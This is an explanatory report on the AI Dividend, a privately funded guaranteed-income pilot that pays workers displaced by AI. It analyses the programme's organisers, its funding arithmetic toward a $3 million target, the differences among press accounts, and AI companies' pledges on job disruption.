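# The AI Dividend's funding: from $300,000 toward $3 million, and who should pay workers displaced by AI

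## What the AI Dividend is and who runs it

The AI Dividend is a small, privately funded programme in the United States that pays $1,000 a month to workers who have lost jobs, pay or work opportunities because of artificial intelligence. Two nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, run the programme. Its first payments went out in the last week of March 2026. The nonprofits began with about $300,000 and planned to support 25 to 50 people for a year. They aimed to pay out $3 million during 2026, mostly by getting the major AI companies to contribute.

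No law requires those companies to give anything, so the programme, though small, is an early practical test of who should support people put out of work by AI. Economists, politicians and the companies themselves mostly argue about that question in the abstract.

The technology journalist Brian Merchant reported the launch in his newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, and other outlets picked up the story from him, including Gizmodo in *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers*. By late May nearly 50 people were taking part, according to Business Insider's *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* (2026). The terms had by then loosened slightly from the $1,000 a month for a year that Merchant had described. Business Insider reported a stipend of "up to" $1,000, and one of the organisers said that support lasts between six and 12 months, so some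 participants may get less than the full $12,000.

### The organisations

The AI Commons Project oversees the payments and decides who gets them. It is a subsidiary of the Fund for Guaranteed Income (F4GI), which is why some reports credit the programme only to F4GI. F4GI is a public charity that started in August 2020. According to *About Fund for Guaranteed Income*, its profile on the donations site Propeller, it set out "to prove a viable path to guaranteed income". It does this by building the software that cash programmes need and assembling political coalitions to support them.

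F4GI's best-known earlier programme is the Compton Pledge, in Compton, California. When the mayor announced it in October 2020, the plan was to pay about 800 low-income residents for two years (Jain Family Institute, *JFI, Mayor Aja Brown, and Fund for Guaranteed Income*, 2020). The Pledge was meant to include people whom ordinary welfare tends to miss, such as informal workers, immigrants of varied legal status and people who had been in prison. F4GI has also supported programmes in Long Beach and Chicago, and another called Pathway to Income Equity.

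The Fund reports making 8,000 payments to 800 families in Compton, $4 million in all, according to InfluenceWatch's *Fund for Guaranteed Income (F4GI)*, a profile on a site that tracks advocacy groups. That averages $500 a payment and $5,000 a family, less than half of what each recipient would get from a full year of the AI Dividend. AICV's *First AI-Specific Cash Assistance Program Launches as UBI Debate Accelerates* (2026), a local brief for California's Coachella Valley, puts the total for all the Fund's programmes at more than $25 million. The Fund's expenses were about $2.7 million in 2022 and, according to the tax data in Cause IQ's *Fund for Guaranteed Income*, about $5 million in 2023, which together make up less than a third of that total. The $25 million could still be right if it includes later years, or money that partner governments paid out through the Fund's systems.

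The same filings show that the organisation had $6.9 million in assets at the end of 2023 and three employees. Foundations have supplied much of its money. InfluenceWatch's list of past donors includes one technology company's foundation, the Amazon Studios Foundation. Nika Soon-Shiong founded F4GI and was still running it in 2024. Nicholas (Nick) Salazar is now its executive director and speaks for the Fund's part in the AI Dividend.

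What We Will is a much younger and more combative group. It describes itself as a worker center, an American term for a body that helps and organises workers outside a conventional union. It grew out of the Tech Workers Coalition, a grassroots labour organisation, in response to the mass layoffs of 2025 and 2026. Its name comes from the nineteenth-century campaign for the eight-hour day, which demanded eight hours for work, eight for rest and eight "for what we will". In February 2026 it held an online meeting with laid-off workers from Amazon and the Washington Post. The invitation, What We Will's *Join Our Mass Call* (2026), promised advice on severance and discussion of campaigns for longer unemployment benefits and a four-day week.

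Kaitlin Cort, a software engineer and programming teacher, founded the AI Dividend. A January 2026 grant application, which Cort and several of the same colleagues wrote under the name Union of the Future Unemployed, describes her work on AI applications for basic income pilots and government benefits, her teaching at coding schools, and her earlier years organising street vendors, domestic workers and massage parlour workers in New York. She told Merchant that watching her students fail to find work moved her to act. The few jobs they did find often consisted of checking AI-written code.

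The plan for cash payments came together quickly. That January application calls for basic income during retraining, but lists such pilots among ideas for one to four years ahead. For the first year, it proposes a $10,000 mutual aid fund and a total budget of $250,000. Two months later, Cort was helping to run a programme with $300,000. The most likely explanation is the partnership with F4GI, since the Fund already knew how to send people money and What We Will had contact with the people who needed it.

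There is some tension in asking AI companies for gifts, because the people doing so were considering a campaign to tax those companies a few months earlier. The January application suggests first campaigning for a New York bill that would put a 2% surcharge on companies that use AI for data mining or displace 15 or more workers. What We Will also organises workers against the way technology companies are using AI, and Cort told Tech Policy Press, for *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, that most newcomers to the group were interested in forming unions.

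### Who can get the money

Applicants fill in a survey on the AI Commons Project's website, and the organisation contacts those who qualify, according to Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month*. In the survey, applicants describe how AI has disrupted their work, according to Gadget Review's *Laid Off by AI?* Staff then assess eligibility and accept people on a rolling basis.

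Cort has stressed that the programme is not just for the technology industry. She said it especially wants to support call center workers, copywriters, journalists, creative workers and data annotators, who label the examples from which AI systems learn. Yet many of the first recipients come from tech. Passages of Merchant's article, copied out by the forum user porcoesphino, describe them in overlapping groups: low-income tech workers, aspiring software engineers who cannot get a first job, and people who lost a tech job and have been looking for more than a year.

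Cort's explanation is that AI has hit software engineering very hard and that she saw pressing need among her own students. Hiring figures give this some support. SignalFire, a firm that tracks employment data, found that big technology companies hired less than half as many new graduates in 2024 as in 2019, though a fall since before the pandemic could have causes other than AI. The organisers' own networks must matter too. What We Will began among tech workers and says it is focusing on them initially, so they were the most likely to hear about the money first, which makes the early cohort a poor guide to which occupations AI has damaged most.

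It is harder to decide whether AI is to blame in a particular case. Gizmodo's report on the launch described "AI washing", in which a company cuts staff for some ordinary reason but attributes the cuts to AI because that appeals to investors. A copywriter laid off this way would have convincing but misleading evidence that AI took the job. It is just as easy to overlook AI's role when it is real, since a company can stop hiring juniors because of AI without announcing it.

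Aspiring engineers are the most difficult case. Someone who has never held a software job has no layoff notice and no former employer to ask. They claim that a job would have existed for them without AI, and no survey can establish that for one person. The organisers chose to include them, which brings in a group that unemployment insurance generally leaves out because it requires a record of recent wages. Including them also stretches the idea of an AI-displaced worker to cover people who had no software job to lose.

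### Training and mentoring

Salazar argues for adding training to the money because each is of little use without the other. Learning to work with AI takes time, cash and connections, and some participants face homelessness. He told Business Insider that in their position "it is very difficult to invest in retraining." He said the aim was for each participant to get another job, since without help they might leave the workforce for good.

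Cort has little faith in the usual online course. She thinks that to get hired, people need a finished project, preferably one that real people use, and AI-related experience for their résumés, and that this takes in-person mentoring. What We Will plans to match tech workers with neighbourhood businesses and local government offices that need software. The worker goes to the client, identifies the problem and builds an AI tool for it, an approach the industry calls forward-deployed engineering. The January application outlined teams of two senior engineers and four to six juniors. One of its sample projects was a tool to detect discrimination in layoff and severance data.

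Cort told Merchant that the programme might have to point some participants towards new careers in healthcare or the skilled trades. What We Will collects material on moving into those fields, as well as into teaching and social services.

More is public about Dean Grey than about any other participant. He drove trucks before moving into technology, where he followed a decade of common career advice and went through several coding bootcamps. He got a short-term contract, but when it ended he applied for hundreds of jobs and could not find another. The AI Dividend gives him a monthly payment, which he called "such a boon", and he is building a chatbot that answers questions about healthcare, unemployment benefits and networking for people who have just lost their jobs. Grey acknowledged that the curriculum was still developing. By May, the programme had also given him structure, some guidance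 and a sense of community. Those are worth having, but this is one man's account after about two months, and he had not yet found a job.

The training also reaches more people than the cash payments. By May the programme was working with about 270 people laid off by Oracle, the business software company. Many had spent years on one old part of a code base and had little exposure to newer tools. The paid group has nearly 50 people, so most of the Oracle workers cannot have been receiving the stipend. The description of the AI Dividend as "working with hundreds" therefore does not mean that hundreds receive monthly payments. Much of the work described on What We Will's website is still in development and needs volunteers.

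### Why this is guaranteed income and not UBI

Guaranteed income is regular cash, with no conditions on how people spend it, for a chosen group over a set time. The Hilton Foundation's *Guaranteed Income* defines it in nearly the same way, as recurring, unconditional payments to a targeted group. Universal basic income (UBI) goes to everyone. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, describes it as a regular, unconditional payment that people receive regardless of their wealth or whether they work. Advocates also normally intend it to be permanent.

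The AI Dividend is guaranteed income by this standard, and Salazar himself says it is not UBI. He told Business Insider that UBI is "universal, unconditional, and it's supposed to be permanent", whereas his programme is for AI-displaced workers and stops after six to 12 months. He called it "conditional" because only workers whom AI has harmed are eligible, but they can spend the money however they like, which is what Merchant meant by "no-strings" in his report.

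The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association of basic income researchers and advocates, made the same objection more curtly. When it reposted the opening of Merchant's article, it added a notice at the top that "basic income" there did not meet its definition (BIEN, 2026). The distinction matters because guaranteed income and UBI differ enormously in cost and face different objections, though InfluenceWatch, for one, treats them as two names for a single idea. Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Business Insider that he could hardly imagine any government making monthly payments to a large part of its population. But he fully supported expanding unemployment insurance and helping people who need to learn new skills. His doubts about UBI therefore count very little against a programme like this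 one.

Business Insider accurately described the AI Dividend as "cash plus", the term for cash that comes with services such as training, mentoring or job referrals. The organisers are collecting data on how the money helps, but they cannot easily separate its effect from that of the services because everyone receives both. If Grey finds a job next year, it could be because $1,000 a month gave him time to look, or because a mentor helped him finish a project that an employer liked.

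### Other plans with the same name

Several politicians have unrelated plans that they also call an "AI dividend". Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives in New York, announced his in April 2026, a few weeks after the pilot's first payments. It would send government money directly to Americans, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). James Talarico, running for the Senate in Texas, put another at the centre of his economic platform. His plan would give every citizen a stake in the AI companies and pay them what he called "royalty checks", according to Knight (2026), in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*.

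The phrase has other uses too. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a petition with more than 1,000 signatures, uses it to mean a permanent income floor for everyone, or UBI. *The AI Dividend*, an academic policy proposal, would charge companies a compulsory fee each time their systems generate something. All of these are versions of a public AI dividend or ways to finance one. They rest on the idea that the public helped create AI and is owed a share of the proceeds. A person therefore need not have lost anything to qualify, whereas the pilot pays people because they have been harmed.

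Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 is the easiest to confuse with the pilot because both involve payments of $1,000. The bill would place half the ownership of the leading AI companies in a public fund worth about $7 trillion and pay Americans $1,000 a year from it (Wright, 2026, *Bernie Sanders’ New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year*). The AI Dividend's full stipend is $1,000 a month.

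## What $300,000 pays for and what $3 million would take

Paying one person $1,000 a month for a year costs $12,000. The $300,000 that the organisers started with could therefore support 25 people for a year or 50 people for six months. Supporting 50 people for a full year would cost $600,000.

The organisers planned to support 25 to 50 people for a year and could already afford to support 25. Supporting 50 required another $300,000, so they may have been counting on new donations even to finish paying the first group.

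These sums assume that every dollar reaches a recipient, but the programme also has to read surveys, assess eligibility and send payments, and it offers mentoring. If a tenth of the $300,000 went on this work, the rest would support 22 people for a year. The launch reports do not break down the money between stipends and other costs. Volunteers may be doing much of the mentoring, since What We Will was looking for them in March. But services can easily cost more than the cash payments. In the January grant application, mutual aid made up only 4% of the proposed budget.

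Three million dollars, ten times the starting sum, would cover a year of monthly payments for 250 people, or 3,000 payments in all. The Fund for Guaranteed Income should be able to send that many without difficulty, since it reports making more than twice as many in Compton, and $3 million is about three-fifths of what it spent in 2023. Choosing the recipients could be slower, because staff have to judge whether AI harmed each applicant. Even so, Oracle alone laid off as many as 30,000 workers in the spring of 2026, and stipends for 250 people would reach fewer than one in 100 of them.

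### Why the starting month matters

The organisers aimed to pay out $3 million during 2026, which is harder than raising $3 million for 250 people. Someone who got their first payment in late March would receive ten monthly payments of $1,000 by the end of December and the last two in 2027. Someone who joined in July would receive only $6,000 in 2026, and someone who joined in October only $3,000. The later people join, the more of them the programme needs to reach its target.

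| If everyone starts in | Payments each in 2026 | People needed to pay out $3 million in 2026 | Cost of a full year for all of them | Part of that cost falling in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | 10 | 300 | $3.6 million | $0.6 million |
| July | 6 | 500 | $6 million | $3 million |
| October | 3 | 1,000 | $12 million | $9 million |
| December | 1 | 3,000 | $36 million | $33 million |

The table assumes no one is already receiving the stipend, so it slightly overstates how many people a later expansion would need to add. If 50 people had received the full stipend since March, they would have been paid $500,000 by the end of the year, and an October expansion would need to add about 830 people instead of 1,000.

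The bigger problem, shown in the last two columns, is that enrolling 1,000 people in October and promising each of them a year of support would commit the organisers to $12 million, four times their target. Offering six months would halve the bill to $6 million, still twice the target. Unless it expected to raise that money, a responsible charity would not enrol so many people just to meet a December deadline.

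A large gift late in the year could therefore help the programme a great deal and still leave it far short of its target. If an AI company had given $3 million on October 1, the organisers could have promised 250 people a full year of payments, but only $750,000 would have reached them by the end of December.

The organisers said they had $300,000, and they planned to pay out $3 million, but neither figure shows how much has reached the workers. Money raised is already in the charity's account, while money promised may arrive in instalments over several years or depend on conditions.

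By late May the programme had nearly 50 participants, and none could have received more than three monthly payments. It had therefore paid out at most about $150,000 in stipends, which is half the starting money and 5% of the target. The true figure was probably lower, because staff accept people on a rolling basis and some participants will have joined after March. To reach $3 million by the end of December, the programme would have had to pay an average of about 400 people a month from June.

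### How the published accounts differ

| Account | People | Payments | The $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIEN, quoting Merchant (March) | 25 to 50 | $1,000 a month for a year | A plan for 2026, with AI companies contributing |
| Gizmodo (March) | 25 to 50 "for the moment" | $1,000 a month | A goal for the end of the year |
| AICV (March) | 25 to 50 at first | $1,000 a month for 12 months | A "stated goal" for 2026 |
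| Gadget Review (March) | 25 to 50 | $1,000 a month for a year | An ambition for late 2026 |
| Business Insider (May) | Nearly 50 | Up to $1,000 a month for six to 12 months | The programme "will distribute" it over one year |

Most of the March accounts draw on Merchant's article, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A newsletter from the ITSA Foundation, a basic income group founded by the advocate Scott Santens, repeats Merchant's figures almost word for word, and Moneywise was still citing his figure of 25 to 50 people later in the spring. Merchant and Business Insider both spoke to the organisers directly, so it is more useful to compare his March account with Business Insider's from May.

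On the number of people, the two do not conflict. Merchant gave a planned range, and by May the programme had nearly filled it.

The looser terms could be a result of that growth. Paying 50 people $1,000 a month for six months costs $300,000, as does paying them an average of $500 a month for a year. If no new money had arrived by May, the organisers could keep all 50 only by shortening some people's support, reducing some payments, or both, and "up to" $1,000 for "six to 12 months" would describe any of these. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and none of the organisers has given it as the reason. They may instead have wanted to be able to stop payments when a participant finds work. At least one participant, Dean Grey, received the full rate. His as-told-to essay *I'm an early participant in a UBI program* (2026) describes a monthly stipend of $1,000.

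Business Insider wrote that the programme "will" distribute $3 million, which had previously been described as a plan. It still gave $300,000 as the initial funding and mentioned no new donor. If the organisers had secured the other $2.7 million by then, that would probably have been the news. Most likely, Business Insider presented their intention as a forecast, so the article is poor evidence that they had the money.

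Business Insider also changed the period from "in 2026" to "over the course of one year". If that year began with the first payments, it would end in late March 2027, and the target would be easier to reach. People joining in October could receive about six payments by then, so 500 of them would be enough, compared with the 1,000 needed to meet the target by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the organisers had moved their deadline or the reporter had just paraphrased it.

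A smaller confusion is over how much the companies would have to give. Gadget Review's summary of the launch said the nonprofits were seeking $3 million from AI companies. Merchant's figure was for payments to workers, and the first $300,000 can count towards it. The organisers would then need $2.7 million more, plus the programme's running costs.

### The 270 Oracle workers

In May the programme was "working with" roughly 270 laid-off Oracle workers, who are not an expanded group of recipients. They could be mistaken for one because paying that many people for a year would cost $3.24 million, close to the target.

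The programme could not have been paying all 270 people from its known funding of $300,000. Their stipends would come to $270,000 a month, so the money would have run out during the second month.

Much of What We Will's known work with Oracle staff was labour organising. Workers from several countries joined a Slack group chat through Cort, and it grew to hundreds of members, according to Tech Policy Press. They wrote to the company asking for better severance. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters, and the workers who sent them had no success.

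Their demands in the *Letter from Current and Former Oracle Employees of Oracle* (2026), which What We Will and the Tech Workers Coalition coordinated, included 16 weeks' base severance plus two weeks for every year of service, and six months of fully subsidised health insurance. They also wanted Oracle to offer each person either six months of career and immigration counselling or a retraining allowance of at least $5,000. If 600 people had taken the allowance, it would have cost Oracle at least $3 million, the amount the AI Dividend hoped to pay out in all of 2026. That money would have come from a former employer, though, and would not have added to the AI Dividend's funds.

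Business Insider's "about 270" may be the people who answered a survey. What We Will and a group of former employees collected written responses from 272 people laid off by Oracle, about matters such as their age, length of service and unvested shares. The two numbers are close, but no one has confirmed that they refer to the same people. Some respondents may well have gone on to get mentoring or project work, and a few could be among the 50 who receive stipends. Still, most readers would take "working with" to mean a much closer connection to the programme than answering a survey.

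The page that carries the severance campaign's letter lists more than 200 confirmed signers and more than 600 people "engaged in conversation". Tech Policy Press later reported that over 600 had signed. More people may have signed in between, or someone may have mistaken the people "engaged in conversation" for signers.

### Who gave the first money, and what has followed

No press report up to early December 2026 identifies who donated the first $300,000. AICV called it "seed funding" without saying where it came from.

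What We Will probably did not supply the seed money. In late March it still described itself as "a new organization, seeking funding", and one of its five core team members was responsible for fundraising. The Fund for Guaranteed Income is a more plausible source, either from its own reserves or through one of the foundations that support it, but this is a guess based on which partner had money. An AI company could also have given the money privately, although none had publicly committed anything by March 25, according to AICV.

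Press coverage up to early December includes no updated total for money raised, no count of people paid after the "nearly 50" in May, and no change to the $3 million target. Public reports therefore don't show how close the programme has come to that target.

This does not mean the fundraising failed. Reporters tend to cover a small charity's launch and then move on, donors sometimes ask for anonymity, and a company may negotiate for months before announcing a gift. But nothing public shows that the programme has grown beyond its first group.

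The Fund's tax return for 2026, which is not due until 2027, may settle part of this. US charities have to report what they give to individuals, so the return could show how much the programme paid and to how many people, provided that the Fund reports the AI Dividend separately from its other cash programmes. It probably will not identify the donors, because the public version of a charity's return normally leaves out their names.

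## What AI companies have done since they were asked

No AI company has publicly said that it gave money to the AI Dividend, and none has publicly refused. Most accounts of the launch mention only "major" or "big" AI companies, and the only company any report names is Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. AICV wrote that the Fund for Guaranteed Income was "actively soliciting contributions" from AI companies including Anthropic, and that none of the major ones had publicly committed money as of March 25.

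That was the week of the first payments, when the companies had hardly had time to answer. Business Insider's article in late May still mentioned no gift from a company, and there is no public information after that. A company may have privately turned the organisers down or ignored them, or it may still be talking to them.

It is also unclear what the organisers asked for. A company can ignore a general appeal in the press more easily than a proposal with a budget and a named sum.

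Meanwhile, some of the biggest AI companies have promised far larger sums to deal with AI's effects on work. The AI Dividend's appeal probably had little influence on these pledges, since companies preparing for layoffs, elections and stock market listings had stronger reasons to act than a request from a $300,000 programme. But the pledges show what kind of project these companies are willing to pay for.

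| Date (2026) | Who | Amount | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 27 | OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Research on AI and the economy, help for workers, ways to share the gains | First projects due later in the year |
| June | Anthropic | $200 million | Trials and pilots of economic policies | Call for proposals in July |
| June | Anthropic | $150 million | Fellowships for people early in their careers | At least 400 host organisations to get $10,000 each |
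| By June 25 | Google | $50 million | Skilled trades | Announced |
| By June 25 | Meta | $115 million | Training for data center jobs | Announced |
| June 25 | Anthropic, OpenAI Foundation, Amazon, Microsoft and others | $500 million | Raise Us, a jobs programme with states and employers | To start in four states |
| October 1 | OpenAI Foundation | $50 million | Grants to local nonprofits | 163 recipients announced |
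| October 18 | Anthropic | 5% of its shares | A fund for the public benefit | Subject to stockholder approval |

These are promises, and $250 million can take years to pay out. Adding up the rows could also count some money twice, because Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation may be funding their parts of Raise Us from their earlier pledges.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its wealth comes from a 26% stake in the company, which was worth $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, according to Soni and Seetharaman of Reuters. In March 2026 OpenAI had promised to invest at least $1 billion through the Foundation within a year, in areas including the life sciences and community programmes. The $250 million was the Foundation's first commitment on economic disruption. It equals less than 0.2% of the stake's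 2025 value, though the Foundation called it an initial sum.

In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba say the money will fund better measurement of how AI affects jobs and wages, support for workers and communities during "near-term disruption", and designs, such as public wealth funds, for a future in which wages make up a much smaller share of income. They do not say how much each will get.

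The AI Dividend would fit best under support for workers. Siddarth and Zaremba wrote that people may need both support while they look for work and help translating their experience into new roles. Like Cort, they do not think ordinary retraining will be enough. They want to judge programmes by whether people end up with better work and more stability. The AI Dividend could at least try to report those outcomes for its first 50 participants.

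The Foundation set no minimum grant and promised open calls for proposals, so a small charity could have a chance. But it also wants pilots "at a meaningful scale". Some of the $250 million won't go to outside groups, because the Foundation is building a team to run projects itself.

The Foundation has shown that it can make small grants. On October 1 it announced the second round of its People-First AI Fund, which gives $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. (OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)). The average grant is about $307,000, close to the $300,000 the AI Dividend started with and enough to pay another 25 people for a year.

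The Foundation's grants are unrestricted and are meant to let local organisations explore how AI could help their work. This year's priorities are community support services, the arts, and journalism. A programme for laid-off workers could plausibly count as a support service. The Foundation highlights three examples in that category: a legal aid office in Bakersfield, a New York group that helps renters, and an organisation that helps rural schools get public money for mental health care. It is unclear from these examples whether either of the AI Dividend's organisers is among the 163.

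### Anthropic's $350 million

In June, Anthropic published recommendations for how the US government should respond to three levels of unemployment caused by AI. It also promised $350 million, with $200 million for research and $150 million for a national fellowship (Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*).

Anthropic also wrote that it was willing to help fund the policies it recommended, including some "not traditionally financed by private firms". Cash support for jobless workers seems to qualify. But the company added that voluntary action could not replace a government response that holds all companies to the same standard. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on sharing the gains from AI, objected that the plan still depended on "the government's checkbook".

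The fellowship, called Claude Corps, places people early in their careers with organisations that could use AI. Anthropic pays the fellows, and at least 400 hosts each get a $10,000 grant and free credits to use Claude, according to Fortune (2026). Those grants total at least $4 million, under 3% of the budget, so most of the money presumably goes on the fellows and running the scheme.

This is close to What We Will's plan to send tech workers into neighbourhood businesses and local government offices. For an aspiring engineer in the AI Dividend, a fellowship might well be better than the stipend, since it offers pay and the work experience that Cort thinks employers want. It would be less useful to an Oracle programmer who has spent 20 years on one code base and is no longer early in their career. Anthropic is selecting people to spread the benefits of AI, whether or not AI has harmed them.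 If one of the AI Dividend's organisers became a host, its $10,000 would not quite cover one person's stipend for a year.

### Would the AI Dividend qualify for a research grant?

The $200 million research fund is a more obvious place to ask for $3 million. According to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, published on July 22, 2026, most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million. At those sizes, the fund would pay for about seven to 40 projects. Anthropic will give more for exceptional proposals but will not directly fund anything below $1 million.

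A request for $3 million, or for the $2.7 million the organisers still needed, is therefore allowed but smaller than Anthropic wants. A request for another $300,000 to keep the existing group going would be too small to consider.

Anthropic accepts proposals from universities, research institutes and nonprofits "with a track record of running field experiments at scale". What We Will is too new to have such a record. The Fund for Guaranteed Income has a better claim to one because it worked on the Compton Pledge with the Jain Family Institute, a research organisation. It might be simplest for a research institute like Jain to lead the application and for the Fund to send the payments.

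The subject is a good match. Anthropic's list of ideas includes:

- relief for workers who have used up their unemployment insurance or never qualified for it
- income support combined with retraining and intensive help finding work
- mentoring and apprenticeships for people whose first jobs AI might absorb

The AI Dividend offers some version of all of these.

Anthropic is also interested in income pilots, but it asks for "longer-duration" payments at "livable levels". The AI Dividend lasts six to 12 months, and its $12,000 a year is below the federal poverty line of around $16,000 for one person. Anthropic wants to learn what people do when their income does not depend on work for long periods, including how they spend their time and how their children develop. Researchers cannot learn this from a stipend that ends within a year and whose organisers want recipients to find another job.

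If the programme paid $2,000 a month for three years, or $72,000 a person, $3 million would support 41 people, compared with 250 on the present terms. Even $5 million would support only 69, and fewer if some of the money went to research. The organisers would probably learn more about a future without work, but they would help far fewer of the people who need money now.

They could instead keep the present stipend and improve the evidence by adding a comparison group, which the programme now lacks. If it found 800 eligible applicants and chose 400 of them by lot, a year of stipends would cost $4.8 million. Surveying both groups would bring the request to more than $5 million, well within Anthropic's preferred range. Turning away eligible people by lot would be unpleasant, but a programme with limited places has to turn people away somehow.

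Anthropic is also open to "creative and ambitious pilots" without a randomised trial, where a trial might add little to what researchers already know. It asks grantees to share findings publicly along the way, and it especially likes pilots that could expand dramatically. The organisers make a similar argument for their own programme, saying they want to test what a safety net for widespread AI disruption could look like. But they would have to show that they could collect good data on many more than 50 people.

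The AI Dividend may also be able to get funding indirectly. Anthropic said it would like to work with partners that can scale up a set of effective small pilots. A larger institution could include the AI Dividend in such a proposal, and the AI Dividend's share could then be less than $1 million. Showing that it is effective would be difficult, since it had been paying people for only four months when Anthropic published these terms.

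Under the July terms, a request for $3 million to pay stipends would probably fail, but a proposal for a $5 million study of the same stipends would have a reasonable chance. The organisers were already asking for money in March, before those terms existed, so this does not explain what happened then.

### Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta

The other large technology companies have mostly put their money into jobs and training. Amazon and Microsoft are among the backers of Raise Us, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched on June 25. It had already secured $500 million and hoped to reach $1 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026), which did not say how much each company gave. IBM, Bank of America and the drug maker Eli Lilly are also backers, so AI companies are paying only part of the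 total.

Raise Us plans to start in four states and test several ways of helping workers. Some, such as career coaching and a programme that helps displaced workers start businesses, are close to what the AI Dividend does. It will also try incentives for companies to retrain staff they would otherwise lay off.

Wage insurance is the closest thing to a stipend. It covers part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes another that pays less. It normally begins only once the person is working again, so Dean Grey would have received nothing while he searched for a job. It also would not help an aspiring engineer who has never earned a software salary.

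Google's $50 million is for skilled trades, and Meta's $115 million is for training that guarantees a job in a data center. Both companies need people to build and run data centers, so this spending helps their own business as well as the trainees. The training could suit the AI Dividend participants whom Cort expects to move into the trades, but probably few of the copywriters and journalists she also hopes to reach. Axios noted that earlier corporate retraining efforts had mixed results. Amazon, for example, spent more than $1 billion on retraining while speeding up warehouse automation.

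None of these four companies' announcements offers unconditional cash to people who are out of work.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic came closer to that idea on October 18, when it announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund could make "direct distributions to specific populations" as well as large donations to nonprofits (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The company gave AI's effect on workers as its example of a problem the fund might address. It wrote that the $200 million for research might not be enough and "bolder approaches may be needed".

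Anthropic wrote that it "might explore" direct distributions to specific populations. Payments to workers who have lost jobs to AI would be one such distribution, but Anthropic has not promised to make any.

Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares to the fund. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in its last private financing round, according to the business news site Zawya. At that valuation, the stake would be worth about $48 billion, more than 30 times all the other pledges in the table combined.

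The stake could also grow. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a certain baseline, the board may add another 2% of the shares. How much this could add depends on a detail that the announcement left open. Suppose the company triples in value from the baseline:

- If each step is half of the original baseline, Anthropic passes four steps, at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times the baseline. The fund could reach 13% of the shares.
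- If each step is 50% above the previous one, it passes only two, at 1.5 and 2.25 times the baseline. The fund could reach 9%.

The board is not required to add anything. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the fund, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, carried by KSL. A high baseline would delay the extra shares for a long time.

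Anthropic is setting up the fund as a limited liability company (LLC) that it wholly owns. It chose this over a charity so that it could move between different forms of giving. A charity must use its assets for charitable purposes, and a donor cannot take a gift back. An LLC has no such general restriction, so it can give to charities, invest in businesses, or pay people who would not count as needy under charity law.

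The Fund for Guaranteed Income, a public charity, already sends cash to people in hardship. For paying displaced workers, the flexibility of an LLC would therefore help mainly if Anthropic wanted to pay everyone in an affected occupation, including those who are comfortably off.

It also leaves Anthropic in control, because shares that a company gives to its own subsidiary have not really left the company. They cost the other owners little until the subsidiary sells them or gives them away, so the announcement moved no money to anyone. For a worker to get $1,000, the fund would have to sell some shares, and someone at Anthropic would have to decide to give the money to workers.

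Anthropic's one firm limit is that the fund's shares cannot pay for lobbying or political donations in any country. That could complicate a gift to What We Will, because some of its members were considering a campaign for a New York tax on companies that use AI. A grant to the Fund for Guaranteed Income, restricted to stipends, would avoid the problem.

Anthropic could instead make payments itself, without the AI Dividend. It would still need a way to find displaced workers, check their claims and send them money. The AI Dividend has been doing this on a small scale since March, so its experience may be the most useful thing it can offer the fund.

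### Whether the stockholders have approved it

News coverage does not show that stockholders have approved the fund. On October 26, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that they still had to approve it and that its recipients and governance were undecided. On November 13, a week before the listing closed, the Associated Press still described the 5% as a pledge (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)).

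Approval should not be hard to get. When Anthropic went public in November, it gave a company owned by its seven co-founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). If the fund goes to an ordinary vote after the listing, the founders can pass it on their own. Stockholders could also have approved it before the listing without much publicity.

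Separately, Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and about half of the company's employees take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they donate. These commitments and the new fund together cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

Some of this giving has gone beyond promises. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that the company had recorded a large non-cash expense for it. Charities also already own part of Anthropic. The listing documents include agreements that let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote the shares of two charitable shareholders (Rijo, 2026, in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

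Anthropic employees could also help fund the AI Dividend by donating shares. A few wealthy employees could cover $3 million without any decision by the company, and the Fund for Guaranteed Income is the kind of organisation that can accept them. Whether Anthropic would match such a gift depends on the rules of its matching programme. An employee's donation would be a personal gift, so it would not show that AI companies accept responsibility for displaced workers.

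### Why large grants, and why now

Anthropic says it makes large grants partly because it ran a smaller version of its economics programme for a year and found it hard to manage many small grants at once. Someone has to read each proposal, agree the terms and check the results, and a $300,000 grant can take nearly as much of this work as one for $10 million. Anthropic also thinks ambitious projects will achieve the most.

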